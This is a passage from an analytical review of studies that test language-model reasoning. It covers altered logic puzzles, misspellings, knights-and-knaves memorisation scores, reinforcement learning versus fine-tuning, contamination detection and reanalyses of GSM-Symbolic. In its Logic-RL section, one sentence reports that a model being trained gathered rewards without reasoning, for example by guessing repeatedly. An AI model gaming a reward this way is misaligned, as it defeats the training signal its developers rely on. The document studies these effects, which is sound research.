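In three of the four GPT-5 errors that Borah and colleagues print, the rewritten problem isn't equivalent to the original. One original rule states that any game selling over a million copies makes a top-ten list. The rewrite gives the converse, that a game must sell that many copies to make the list. GPT-5 responded that high sales then don't guarantee a place, and was marked wrong. In another problem, a speaker points to a boy as "the son of the only son of my grandfather", which makes him the speaker's brother. The rewrite replaces "grandfather" with "great-grandfather's only grandson", which describes the speaker's father. The boy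 is now the son of a male speaker, as GPT-5 answered, but the answer key still gives "brother". The third rewrite omits the fact that two walkers set off in opposite directions.

Four examples are too few to show how common such faults are, but they make GPT-5's 42-point drop on the logic questions unreliable as a measure of reasoning. GPT-4o also wrote the rewordings in *FormInv*. Thomas and Thomas audited 15 that changed a connective and found seven wrong, typically because "if and only if" had replaced a one-way "if". They recommend inspecting any rewording that most models fail after passing the original.

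### Are the new forms harder?

Borah and colleagues also tested two students, who averaged 99% accuracy on both the original and the rewritten questions. This suggests that people can answer the rewritten questions, though they may have needed much longer to do so. Such high scores are hard to reconcile with the faulty examples, unless the faults are rare or the students already knew the intended answers. CRTBench has no human comparison, and its triple negations would slow most readers down.

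The length of a model's reasoning also indicates how difficult a problem is for it. In Jiang and Zhai's ordering problems, the rewording turns "Amy is in front of Bob" into "Bob is behind Amy", which adds no negation. GPT-5.4 at high effort solved nearly all the problems with up to 1,024 people in both forms, but it used an average of 3,455 reasoning tokens on the reworded problems and 2,052 on the originals.

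In the same study, shuffling the premises and the list of names changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Also reversing every comparison lowered accuracy by another 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and another 11.2 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

The reworded form is sometimes easier than the original. When the problems used "left" and "right", GPT-4.1 scored 70.9% on the originals and 83.8% on the reworded versions. It answered "yes" to 78% of the originals, although "yes" was correct for only half. Accuracy can therefore differ between two forms because particular words bias the model towards one answer.

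*MathAdv* (2026) reports that when experts rewrote theorems by hand, most models went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, though the counts were small. Either added difficulty or familiarity with the original theorems would produce this pattern.

### Misspelled words with the logic intact

Changing individual words helps to separate the effect of wording from that of logic. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) altered a tenth of the words in questions on reading, common sense and arithmetic by hitting neighbouring keys, swapping adjacent letters or inserting fillers such as "um". On arithmetic, Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% with clean text, 84.0% with fillers and 56.9% with swapped letters.

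Extra words therefore barely lowered accuracy, but misspellings lowered it a great deal. Zhu and colleagues attribute this drop to the tokenizer, which splits a misspelled word into unusual pieces. Misspellings in the relevant part of an arithmetic problem lowered accuracy by 21.0 points, compared with 2.5 points for misspellings in an irrelevant sentence. A model can thus fail a rewritten problem by misreading the words, without making any error in logic.

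Some of the answers counted as arithmetic errors may be correct for the altered problem. Swapping the digits of 12, for example, gives 21, which changes the problem and its answer. When a swap affected a number, models failed 77% of the problems they had previously solved, compared with 33% when it affected only words.

More reasoning didn't make GPT-5.4 more robust to misspellings. Across all four tasks, neighbouring-key errors lowered its accuracy from 90.8% to 81.5% without reasoning and from 90.5% to 75.8% with high reasoning effort. The test had only 100 questions per task, so the 5.7-point difference between the two scores with misspellings is about as large as its margin of error.

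## Altered puzzles as a measure of memorisation

A memorised answer stays correct when a puzzle is reworded without changing its meaning, but a small change to the logic can make it wrong. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) made such changes to the logic of knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which each person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies.

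### Solving and altering a puzzle

In one two-person puzzle, Oliver claims that he is a knight and that Jacob is a knave. Jacob claims that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is one, or in other words, that they are the same kind.

If Jacob is a knight, his claim is true, so Oliver is also a knight. If Jacob is a knave, his claim is false, so the two are of different types and Oliver is again a knight. Either way, Oliver's own claim is true, so Jacob is a knave.

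Every such puzzle is a satisfiability problem. Let Bᵢ mean that person i is a knight, and let Sᵢ be that person's statement. A solution is a choice of roles that makes

(B₁ ⇔ S₁) ∧ (B₂ ⇔ S₂) ∧ … ∧ (Bₙ ⇔ Sₙ)

true. Each bracket requires a person to be a knight exactly when their statement is true.

The generator in Xie and colleagues' program draws a random statement for each of two to eight people. A solver then tries every combination of roles and keeps the puzzle only if exactly one combination works. The perturber changes either one person's whole statement or a single claim within it, and accepts the change only if the new puzzle also has exactly one solution, different from the old one. The program can also make four changes that affect only the language.

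| Change | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | As above | Oliver is a knight, Jacob a knave |
| One claim | Oliver claims that he and Jacob are both knights | Both are knights |
| One statement | Oliver claims that if he is a knight, so is Jacob | Both are knights |
| Unusual names | Oliver becomes Zephyr | Same roles |
| Other role words | Knights and knaves become saints and sinners | Same roles in the new words |
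| Order | Jacob's statement comes first | Same roles |
| Reversed roles | Knights lie and knaves tell the truth | Oliver is a knave, Jacob a knight |

### The memorisation score

The consistency ratio is the share of solved puzzles that a model still solves after the alteration. Xie and colleagues combine it with accuracy:

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio).

Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 54 of those 90 after the alteration. Its accuracy is 0.9 and its consistency ratio is 54/90, or 0.6, so its score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.36, the fraction of puzzles it solved only in their original form. For a family of two versions, the score equals accuracy on the original minus family consistency.

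A low score suggests reasoning only if accuracy is high. A model that solves 95 of 100 puzzles and fails 5 of those once they are altered scores 0.05, but so does a model that solves only 5 and fails all of them once they are altered. Tighidet and colleagues give the same warning about small gaps between real and invented names. In their tests, Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of 1.37 percentage points but ranked seventh in accuracy.

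A high score doesn't prove memorisation either. A model that has never seen the puzzles and solves each version independently with probability a has an expected score of a(1 − a), which is 0.25 at 50% accuracy. As with other alterations, the model may also fail the altered puzzles because they are harder or because a shortcut no longer works. A higher score on training puzzles than on new puzzles from the same generator would be better evidence, because the main difference is that the model has seen the training puzzles. Errors that repeat the original answer would be more direct evidence still, and Tighidet and colleagues looked for these in their own tests.

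### Fine-tuning on the puzzles

Xie and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two models from 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-8B. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a small set of examples. They trained separate copies of each model on each size of puzzle, using 200 puzzles for two people and 1,000 for each larger size. They trained some copies on questions and answers alone, and others on worked solutions as well. Before this training, GPT-4o-mini solved 63% of two-person puzzles, 42% of three-person puzzles and 1% of eight-person puzzles.

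GPT-4o-mini learned to solve nearly all of its three- and five-person training puzzles. Memorisation scores rose with puzzle size, reaching about 0.5 on the eight-person training puzzles. This fits the idea that models memorise more when a task is hard to learn. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) reports a similar pattern using a different measure, which scores individual tokens for memorisation. The scores averaged 0.46 on applied mathematics and 0.38 on a simple capitalisation task.

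On puzzles with five or eight people, the fine-tuned models were less consistent on training puzzles than on new ones, which suggests memorisation. On three-person puzzles, they were about equally consistent on both sets, so inconsistency there is little evidence of memorisation.

Changing the logic lowered accuracy more than changing names or the order of the statements. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that the models could understand the same puzzle in different words. But a model that had memorised the pattern of roles would also still be correct when only the names change. The small effect of these changes is therefore compatible with memorisation as well as reasoning.

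When knights lied and knaves told the truth, accuracy on the training puzzles fell almost to zero, and Llama3-8B's memorisation score was about 0.8. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models associate knights with honesty and disregard the new definition, which would be a form of belief bias. A model could make this error in at least two ways. It could repeat the stored answer, which is now wrong about every person, or it could work out correctly who is lying and then call the liars knaves out of habit. Both produce the same answer, so accuracy can't distinguish them. Xie and colleagues treat this alteration as a special case and rely mainly on the others.

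### Evidence of reasoning alongside memorisation

The same models also got better at puzzles they hadn't seen. Training on puzzles of one size generally improved results on both smaller and larger ones. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no worked solutions, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles and about 90% of those with four or five people. Random guessing would solve one eight-person puzzle in 256. There are about 10²⁴ possible eight-person puzzles of this kind, so the model can't have stored more than a tiny fraction of them.

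This is the strongest evidence that the models learned something general, though Xie and colleagues leave open the possibility that the models learned shortcuts that work for only some puzzles. With 10,000 training puzzles, adding worked solutions usually raised accuracy further. But it also led GPT-4o-mini to sometimes list the same assumptions repeatedly on two-person puzzles without reaching a conclusion, perhaps because it had trained only on longer solutions.

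A second piece of evidence is that the models became more consistent as training went on, even while their memorisation scores rose. Both can happen because the score is accuracy multiplied by the share of solved puzzles that the model fails once they are altered. For example, if accuracy rises from 30% to 95% while that share falls from 80% to 50%, the score doubles from 0.24 to about 0.48. The model then solves more puzzles only in their original form, but these are a smaller share of all the puzzles it solves.

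Xie and colleagues also looked for signs of reasoning in the activations of Llama3-8B. They gave it puzzles, each followed by a true or false conclusion such as "Oliver is a knight", and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activations whether the conclusion was true. The probe was nearly perfect in the middle layers of the models fine-tuned on answers alone. For puzzles with more people, it became accurate only in later layers, as one would expect if those puzzles needed more computation.

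The near-perfect figure is weak evidence because the researchers measured it on the same 400 examples they used to fit the probe. Each activation in Llama3-8B contains 4,096 numbers, enough for a linear classifier to separate 400 examples even if the numbers carried no information about the truth. The comparison with the original model, where accuracy was usually below 90%, is more informative. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) adds evidence from intervention, showing that adjusting an internal feature while a model ran reduced reasoning errors. The feature is inactive when models generalise poorly to altered problems.

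Xie and colleagues also trained models on wrong answers, which they made by reversing the role of at least one randomly chosen person in each answer. Llama3-8B still improved on new puzzles. The researchers suggest that it learned from the roles that remained correct, but these may have been a minority. If every possible number of reversals was equally likely, an average of 60% of the roles in a five-person puzzle were wrong. Some of the gain may instead have come from learning the answer format, although the prompt already included an example of it.

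The result also didn't extend to GPT-4o-mini. Training it on five-person puzzles with only wrong answers brought no improvement and made it worse at easier puzzles. It did improve when no more than half of the answers were wrong. The evidence that models can tolerate some wrong answers in training is therefore stronger than the evidence that they can learn from wrong answers alone.

The researchers tried to predict which solved puzzles a model would fail after alteration (memorised) and which it would still solve (consistent). They measured success by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random memorised puzzle above a random consistent one, where 0.5 is chance. For three-person puzzles, classifiers using features such as word choice and length had an AUC of 0.63 for GPT-4o-mini trained on answers and 0.79 for the version trained on worked solutions. These features therefore partly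 predict which puzzles a model solves consistently, but no clear rule separates the two groups.

### Reinforcement learning on puzzles

Reinforcement learning might encourage less memorisation than fine-tuning, because it rewards solutions the model writes itself instead of teaching it to reproduce given text. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Logic-RL* by training Qwen2.5-7B on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven people. A program gave 2 points for a fully correct answer and deducted 1.5 for a wrong one and 2 for one it couldn't parse. It also added or deducted a point for the format, because the model had earlier collected rewards without reasoning, for example by guessing repeatedly.

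| People | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 49% | 40% | 25% | 11% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 99% | 99% | 94% | 92% | 91% | 80% | 67% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 99% | 98% | 97% | 95% | 94% | 89% | 83% |

The two- and eight-person puzzles were outside the training range, so the gains on them can't come from memorised puzzles. Comparisons with other models are less reliable. OpenAI's o1 solved 20% of eight-person puzzles in this study but 86% in the earlier one, possibly because the researchers used different versions or settings.

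Xie, Gao and colleagues then measured the memorisation score by changing one person's statement or the order of the statements. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on its own shortest correct solutions. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on new puzzles slightly, while the memorisation score rose quickly. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy much more, with little or no increase in the score, so its benefits carried over to these altered puzzles. The study didn't test reversing the roles of knights and knaves, a change the earlier models had failed to handle.

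The researchers concluded, as other studies had, that fine-tuning memorises while reinforcement learning generalises. But one method may have had more to learn from than the other. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that the experiments behind this conclusion varied considerably, and that an influential one trained without long chains of thought. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning can match or beat reinforcement learning when the training data are suitable.

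Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compared reinforcement learning and fine-tuning more fairly by matching the amount of data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on other kinds of reasoning, where reinforcement learning raised its average score from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem did worse. Fine-tuning on about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had used, came close. Fine-tuning did about as well as reinforcement learning when the researchers added about 98,000 solutions with wrong final answers, to match the total number that reinforcement learning had used. They suggest that the wrong solutions still contained useful steps.

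Larger training sets also covered more of the rarer solution methods, which may explain why they helped. These experiments didn't use logic puzzles, but they give good reason to doubt that fine-tuning itself caused the memorisation in *Logic-RL*. A model that sees only one short solution per puzzle has less chance to learn a general method.

Training on puzzles can also change how a model approaches other problems. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), a model fine-tuned only on puzzles checked its work more often on hard mathematics problems, with checks rising from 0.1 to 4.0 per solution. It also began to try hypotheses and backtrack. Such transfer isn't guaranteed. In *PuzzleCraft* (2025), models that process images and text improved on the visual puzzle they had practised with reinforcement learning but got worse at other kinds.

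### Gains that may come from leaked problems

*Logic-RL* also reports that its model improved on its starting scores by 125% on AIME and 38% on AMC, two American mathematics competitions. The training included no mathematics, but the model may have seen the competition problems beforehand, which weakens the evidence that the gains reflect general reasoning.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for memorisation by giving models the first 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 34% of AMC problems, while Llama3.1-8B never did. Qwen2.5-7B's rate on AIME problems was 13% for 2024 and zero for 2025. *Logic-RL* tested its model on AMC problems from 2022 and 2023 and AIME problems from 2021 to 2024. Its gains on these competitions are therefore weaker evidence of improved reasoning than its gains on newly generated eight-person puzzles.

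Leaked problems could also explain why some models improve when the rewards contain no information. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, and its accuracy rose on MATH-500, a set of public problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, this model reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. On a benchmark released later, the figures were 0% and 2%. On arithmetic problems that the researchers newly generated, correct rewards produced steady improvement, but random rewards did not.

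Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards helped the model retrieve stored answers. But the model initially did poorly on MATH-500 with the standard chat format, and much of its apparent gain only brought it up to the level it could already reach without that format.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that contamination can't be the whole explanation, because random rewards also improved some versions of OLMo 2 on synthetic mathematics problems. One version's score rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the researchers replaced the training questions with random tokens and left only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Without that instruction, it barely improved. The model had no problems or useful rewards to learn from, so it must have become better at using abilities it already had.

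The highest scores overstate the usual effect. In another experiment, the best of 16 runs rose from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain was 4.5 points. The synthetic problems may also have resembled some of OLMo's training data. Even so, the results make gains from reinforcement learning on puzzles harder to interpret. If a model scores higher on new puzzles, stored answers can't be the cause, but the training may have brought out an existing ability instead of creating one.

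### Detecting puzzles used in training

If developers keep their training data secret, outsiders need another way to find out whether a model was trained on a test. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) notes that contamination is becoming more likely and harder to detect as benchmarks enter the later stages of training. Most detection methods look for text that a model assigns unusually high probability. This works less well after reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers without training the model to reproduce a particular text. In a small experiment with mathematics problems, *From Representation to Readout* (2026) found a far stronger trace of the training problems after fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning.

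In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used knights-and-knaves puzzles to develop a different method. They ask a model to solve a puzzle, show it its own solution and ask for another. They compare how uncertain the model was at each token of the two solutions. If the patterns are very similar, the model may have settled on one way of solving the puzzle during training. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) supports the idea behind this test by reporting that reinforcement learning narrows a model's solutions to training problems to a few recurring patterns.

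The new method distinguished puzzles Qwen2.5-7B had practised from new ones with an AUC of 0.66, compared with 0.40 to 0.54 for existing methods. Its AUC for DeepSeek-Math-7B was 0.63. At these levels, it would rank a practised puzzle above a new one only about two times in three, so it is too unreliable to show whether a model has seen a particular puzzle.

Generating new puzzles removes the need to check whether a model has already seen them, but the model may have trained on other puzzles from the same generator. Knights-and-knaves puzzles are still used for reinforcement learning. The version in *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) varies the names and replaces knights and knaves with pairs such as heroes and villains. For a model trained this way, two of Xie and colleagues' language changes are no longer out-of-distribution, so passing them is weak evidence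 of how it would handle an unfamiliar change.

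## Changed names and numbers in arithmetic problems, and how to tell a real drop from noise

School arithmetic problems are easy to alter in the same way as logic puzzles, because a program can compute the answer for the new numbers. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with GSM8K, a public set of more than 8,000 word problems that many models have probably seen in training. People often cite the resulting drops in accuracy as evidence that language models can't reason, but later studies dispute the size and cause of the drops.

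### Turning a problem into a template

In one GSM8K problem, Sophie has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys, and the question is how many balls were in the tube. The answer is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14.

The template for this problem replaces "Sophie", "nephew" and each number with a variable. A program then picks new values under conditions that keep the problem consistent, such as requiring the counts of the four kinds of toy to add up to the total.

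Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote templates for 100 test problems and filled in each template 50 times to make 50 sets of 100 problems. They read ten samples from every template and rechecked any problem that fewer than two models had solved. They then tested 25 models, mostly small open ones, with eight worked examples in the prompt.

### Names, numbers and added clauses

The table shows average accuracy when only the names changed, only the numbers, or both.

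| Model | Originals | New names | New numbers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 87.0% | 88.6% | 83.1% | 79.1% |
| Phi-3-medium | 89.0% | 91.8% | 89.0% | 82.5% |
| Phi-3-small | 89.0% | 88.4% | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 89.1% | 84.9% | 82.1% |
| Mathstral 7B | 80.0% | 81.0% | 77.3% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 75.6% | 75.5% | 74.6% |

Changing only the names did not lower accuracy on average, and five of the six models scored slightly higher with the new names. An ordinary new name is as easy to copy as the old one, unlike the random strings in disguised planning problems. Accuracy still varied by one or two points between sets that differed only in their names, so some individual answers changed, which violates the invariance condition. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

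Changing the numbers lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points in four of the models. Changing both the names and the numbers lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 points in five of the models.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also changed the number of clauses. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, and the task is to find the price of a 60-minute call. A harder version adds another price cut after 25 minutes, and the hardest also adds a 25% discount if the bill exceeds $10.

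| Model | One clause fewer | Standard | One more | Two more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 84.4% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.5% | 91.7% | 81.1% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 94.4% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% |
| o1-preview | 93.6% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% |

Gemma's accuracy fell faster than a constant success rate per clause would predict, which Mirzadeh and colleagues took as a sign of pattern matching. But they acknowledged that a clause doesn't always add exactly one step. The discount clause, for example, requires comparing the bill with a threshold and then working out a percentage. The reasoning model o1-preview showed no decline.

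The largest drops in accuracy came from adding clauses that shouldn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Clauses like this lowered accuracy by 65.7 points for Phi-3-mini, 32.0 for GPT-4o and 17.5 for o1-preview.

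From these results, Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that current models aren't capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. One of their own experiments doesn't fit this hypothesis well. They put eight solved versions of the same problem in the prompt, without the irrelevant clause, so a model only had to copy the method. Gemma 2B improved from 4.7% to 48.3%, but Llama 3 8B Instruct only from 18.6% to 19.6%. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, suggest that such models may have trouble matching patterns in the prompt.

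### When a drop could be chance

Suppose a model answers 100 original problems and one variant of each. Six answers go from right to wrong and three from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by 3 points. (The memorisation score would count only the six losses.) The 91 problems with the same result in both versions say nothing about the direction of the effect. If the alteration made no difference, each of the other nine would be equally likely to change either way. The probability of a split at least as uneven as six to three, in either direction, is

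2 × (84 + 36 + 9 + 1) / 2⁹ ≈ 0.51.

This is an exact two-sided sign test, and it gives no reason to believe the drop is real. Six losses and no gains would give a p-value of 0.03. The test needs the result for each problem, not just the accuracy, because a 3-point drop could also come from three losses and no gains, or from 20 losses and 17 gains.

Fifty variants per template complicate the analysis, because a model that finds one version of a problem easy will probably find the others easy too. If a share ρ of the variation in answers comes from differences between templates, n problems with m per template are worth only

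n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones for estimating average accuracy. With ρ = 0.5, the 5,000 new problems are worth about 196.

Mirzadeh and colleagues' significance test compared the 50 new scores with the original score as if the original were exact, although it comes from only 100 answers. The test found a highly significant difference for o1-mini, which scored 93.0% on the originals and 94.5% on the variants. Two more correct answers on the originals would have reversed the difference.

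They also found it noteworthy that accuracy varied between the 50 sets at all. Ivanova and colleagues reply that some variation is inevitable if a model ever makes arithmetic mistakes. For 100 independent questions and a success rate p, the standard deviation of the score is 100 × √(p(1 − p)/100) points. This gives 4.1 for Gemma 2 9B Instruct, whose scores had a standard deviation of 3.0. The formula also gives more variation as accuracy falls towards 50%, so greater variation on harder problems isn't in itself evidence of pattern matching. But it doesn't account for all the variation, since Phi-3.5-mini's scores had a standard deviation of 6.3 points with two added clauses, and the formula's maximum is 5.0.

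### A second look at 20 models

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the open models again and analysed the answers with a mixed-effects logistic model. This kind of model estimates the odds of a correct answer from two things: how hard the template is, and whether the problem is an original or a variant. Each template gets its own baseline difficulty, so the model compares variants with the original they came from and doesn't mistake 50 related answers for 50 independent ones. In symbols, for a problem from template t,

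log(odds of a correct answer) = a + uₜ + b × variant,

where uₜ is the template's baseline, "variant" is 0 for an original and 1 for a new version, and b is the effect of interest. Długosz and colleagues fitted the model to 2,000 resampled sets of templates to see how much b varied.

Accuracy fell in 19 of the 20 models, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. The drop was significant at the 5% level in eight models. An odds ratio of 0.5 in the table means the odds of a correct answer were half as high on a variant as on the original.

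| Model | Originals | Variants | p-value | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, adjusted for number size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 39.7% | <0.001 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87% | 79.4% | 0.013 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69% | 61.1% | 0.024 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 36% | 27.5% | 0.025 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55% | 47.4% | 0.026 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 2B | 19% | 12.0% | 0.030 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
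| Mathstral 7B | 82% | 75.1% | 0.042 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 31% | 22.8% | 0.043 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Twenty tests at the 5% level produce one false positive on average even if nothing has changed. After a correction for this, only Phi-2's drop remained significant.

Ivanova and colleagues had earlier analyzed the published averages and found that, out of 25 models, three did significantly worse on the variants and one did better. Two of those four results look unreliable. Mirzadeh and colleagues' table gives five base models exactly the same average and standard deviation on the variants as their instruction-tuned versions, which looks like a copying error. The five include Llama 3 8B, the model that seemed to improve, and Gemma 7B, one of the three that seemed to do worse. The table gives Gemma 7B 25.6% on the variants, but Długosz and colleagues measured 47.7%.

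The lack of significance for most models doesn't show that they were unaffected. Each template has only one original, and this limits the precision of the comparison. If v is the average variance of a single answer within a template, the standard error of the drop is roughly

√(v/100 + v/5,000).

Adding variants shrinks only the second term, so even an unlimited number would reduce the error by only about 1%. With v = 0.1, a plausible value for these models, the margin of error is about ±6 points, so the test could easily miss a real drop of 5 points.

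The drop across nearly all the models is therefore more informative than any single p-value. But the models all answered the same 100 original problems. If those have easier numbers than the variants, every model will tend to do worse on the variants, whether or not it has memorised anything.

### How much larger numbers explain

The variants contain larger numbers than the original problems. In the toy problem, the template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the number of bouncy balls from 85 to 200, so it can never reproduce the original values of 62 and 14. Długosz and colleagues compared the numbers in the problem texts and found a clear shift upwards, with the two distributions differing by up to 12 percentage points. Mirzadeh and colleagues had concluded that the range of numbers doesn't increase significantly, but they based this on how many digits the final answers have.

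To adjust for this, they added up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in each problem. The sum is 5.1 for the original toy problem, with 31, 8, 9 and 62, and 7.6 for a version with 50, 40, 60 and 300. The last column of the table gives the results of the mixed-effects model with this sum included.

Four of the eight drops were no longer significant after the adjustment for number size, but that doesn't mean number size explains them. On the logarithmic scale that the statistical model uses, number size accounts for about half of the effect in Phi-3.5-mini and 40% in Mistral 7B Instruct. It accounts for only about a fifth in Gemma 2B, even though that drop also lost significance. It explains almost nothing in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Mathstral.

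The result for Phi-3.5-mini agrees with a separate experiment. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often the model added numbers of different lengths correctly, then estimated its chance of getting all three operations in the toy problem right. The estimate was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges that include the original values. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the difference was less than a percentage point.

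Both groups of critics argue that an arithmetic slip isn't a failure of reasoning, since the model may have chosen the right operations. Długosz and colleagues tested this by asking the eight models to write a short Python program, which an interpreter then ran. Number size no longer had a significant effect on any of the models. Phi-2, which had lost 20 points with the original prompt, scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants, so most of its drop must have come from doing the calculations rather than setting them up.

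They also tried two other prompts that changed only the wording and layout of the worked examples. With these and two programming prompts, five of the eight models never showed a significant drop. The drop remained significant for Phi-2 with both text prompts and for Gemma 2B with one of them. Phi-3.5-mini had a barely significant drop with one of the programming prompts, which is weak evidence after 32 tests.

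Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral other than patterns learned in training. The new prompts are of little use for Llama 3 8B, because the two text prompts reduced its accuracy on the original problems from 55% to 21% and 16%, and the model often gave empty answers.

### Clauses that may not be irrelevant

Długosz and colleagues didn't study the added clauses. The drops from irrelevant clauses are far too large to be due to chance, and Ivanova and colleagues found them significant for every model. The dispute is over whether the clauses are really irrelevant.

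*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a new version of this test, run in March 2026 on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues hadn't released their problems with irrelevant clauses, so the new test used 945 clauses written by Claude Opus 4.6. These produced almost the same drop as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then classified only 117 of the clauses as truly irrelevant. On problems with those clauses, accuracy fell by at most 2 points, which wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero.

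One rejected clause says that officials later reviewed three of a basketball player's three-pointers and counted them as two-pointers. Anyone adding up the player's points should take that into account. Ambiguity therefore explains at least some of the errors on the new clauses, and probably some of those in the original study.

This doesn't explain all of the errors. In one original problem, Liam buys supplies at stated current prices, and the text adds that prices were 10% lower last year. Asked what he should pay now, o1-preview wrongly took 10% off. The audit may also have made the new test too easy, since other models can likely ignore the clauses that one strong model finds plainly irrelevant. When a second auditor kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, the drop was still indistinguishable from zero.

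The original claim about irrelevant clauses holds only in a weaker form. Models from 2024 made some clear errors, but GPT-4o, which lost 32 points in the original study, showed no reliable drop on the audited clauses. Small open models probably do become less accurate on average when the numbers change, but part of that drop occurs because the new numbers are larger. Neither result shows that the models can't reason, because a model can misjudge which facts matter, or add incorrectly, while still working out a solution to an unfamiliar problem.

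### New stories with the same calculation

In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of larger numbers by keeping the calculation and changing the story. A problem about people catching a plague might become one about the spread of a rumour or a fire. Language models wrote the new versions either by inventing a question to fit the original solution or by changing the scenario while keeping all its numbers. A program checked that the numbers matched, and another model checked that the story made sense. Two people then reviewed every problem and removed the fewer than 3% they rated as poor.

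The researchers ran each of 14 model configurations at least five times per problem. They applied the method to GSM8K and to the GSM-Symbolic problems, which already had new names and numbers. The table shows the change in accuracy from the originals, in percentage points.

| Model | Paraphrase | New story | GSM-Symbolic | GSM-Symbolic with new story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | −0.1 | −2.6 | −1.3 | −7.6 |
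| GPT-5.1, minimal reasoning | −2.0 | −4.7 | −2.2 | −11.3 |
| o3 | −0.2 | −3.4 | −2.2 | −8.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.8 | −3.5 | −0.9 | −6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −1.1 | −6.8 | −3.4 | −9.7 |

All 14 configurations did significantly worse on the new stories. Memorized answers can't easily explain the drop, because they would still be correct on the new stories. Familiar wording could have helped on the original stories, for instance by making the right operations easier to identify.

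The way Singh and colleagues selected problems probably exaggerates the drops. They first gave each new problem to three other models, including GPT-4o, and kept it if some of the models solved it and others didn't. If all three succeeded or all three failed, they kept the problem only if its wording was moderately similar to the original's. This favours problems that at least one capable model gets wrong, which are likely to be hard for other models too. At the strictest setting, which removes every problem on which the three models all succeed or all fail, the average relative drop was about 28%. Selecting original problems in the same way would also lower accuracy, even with no change to the story, so a fair comparison needs to apply the same filter to the original and new problems.

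### Graded changes to the same 100 problems

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, August 2026) altered the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic in seven ways. Six keep the original answer: rewording, typing errors, new formatting, irrelevant sentences, extra background and conflicting instructions. The seventh makes the problem unanswerable, so the model should point this out. Each type of change has five levels, which for most types depend on how much of the text actually changed, not how much the generator was asked to change. Automatic checks accepted 4,473 of 5,673 candidates.

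The table shows what Golsefid calls stability, which is accuracy with more weight on problems whose text changed more.

| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
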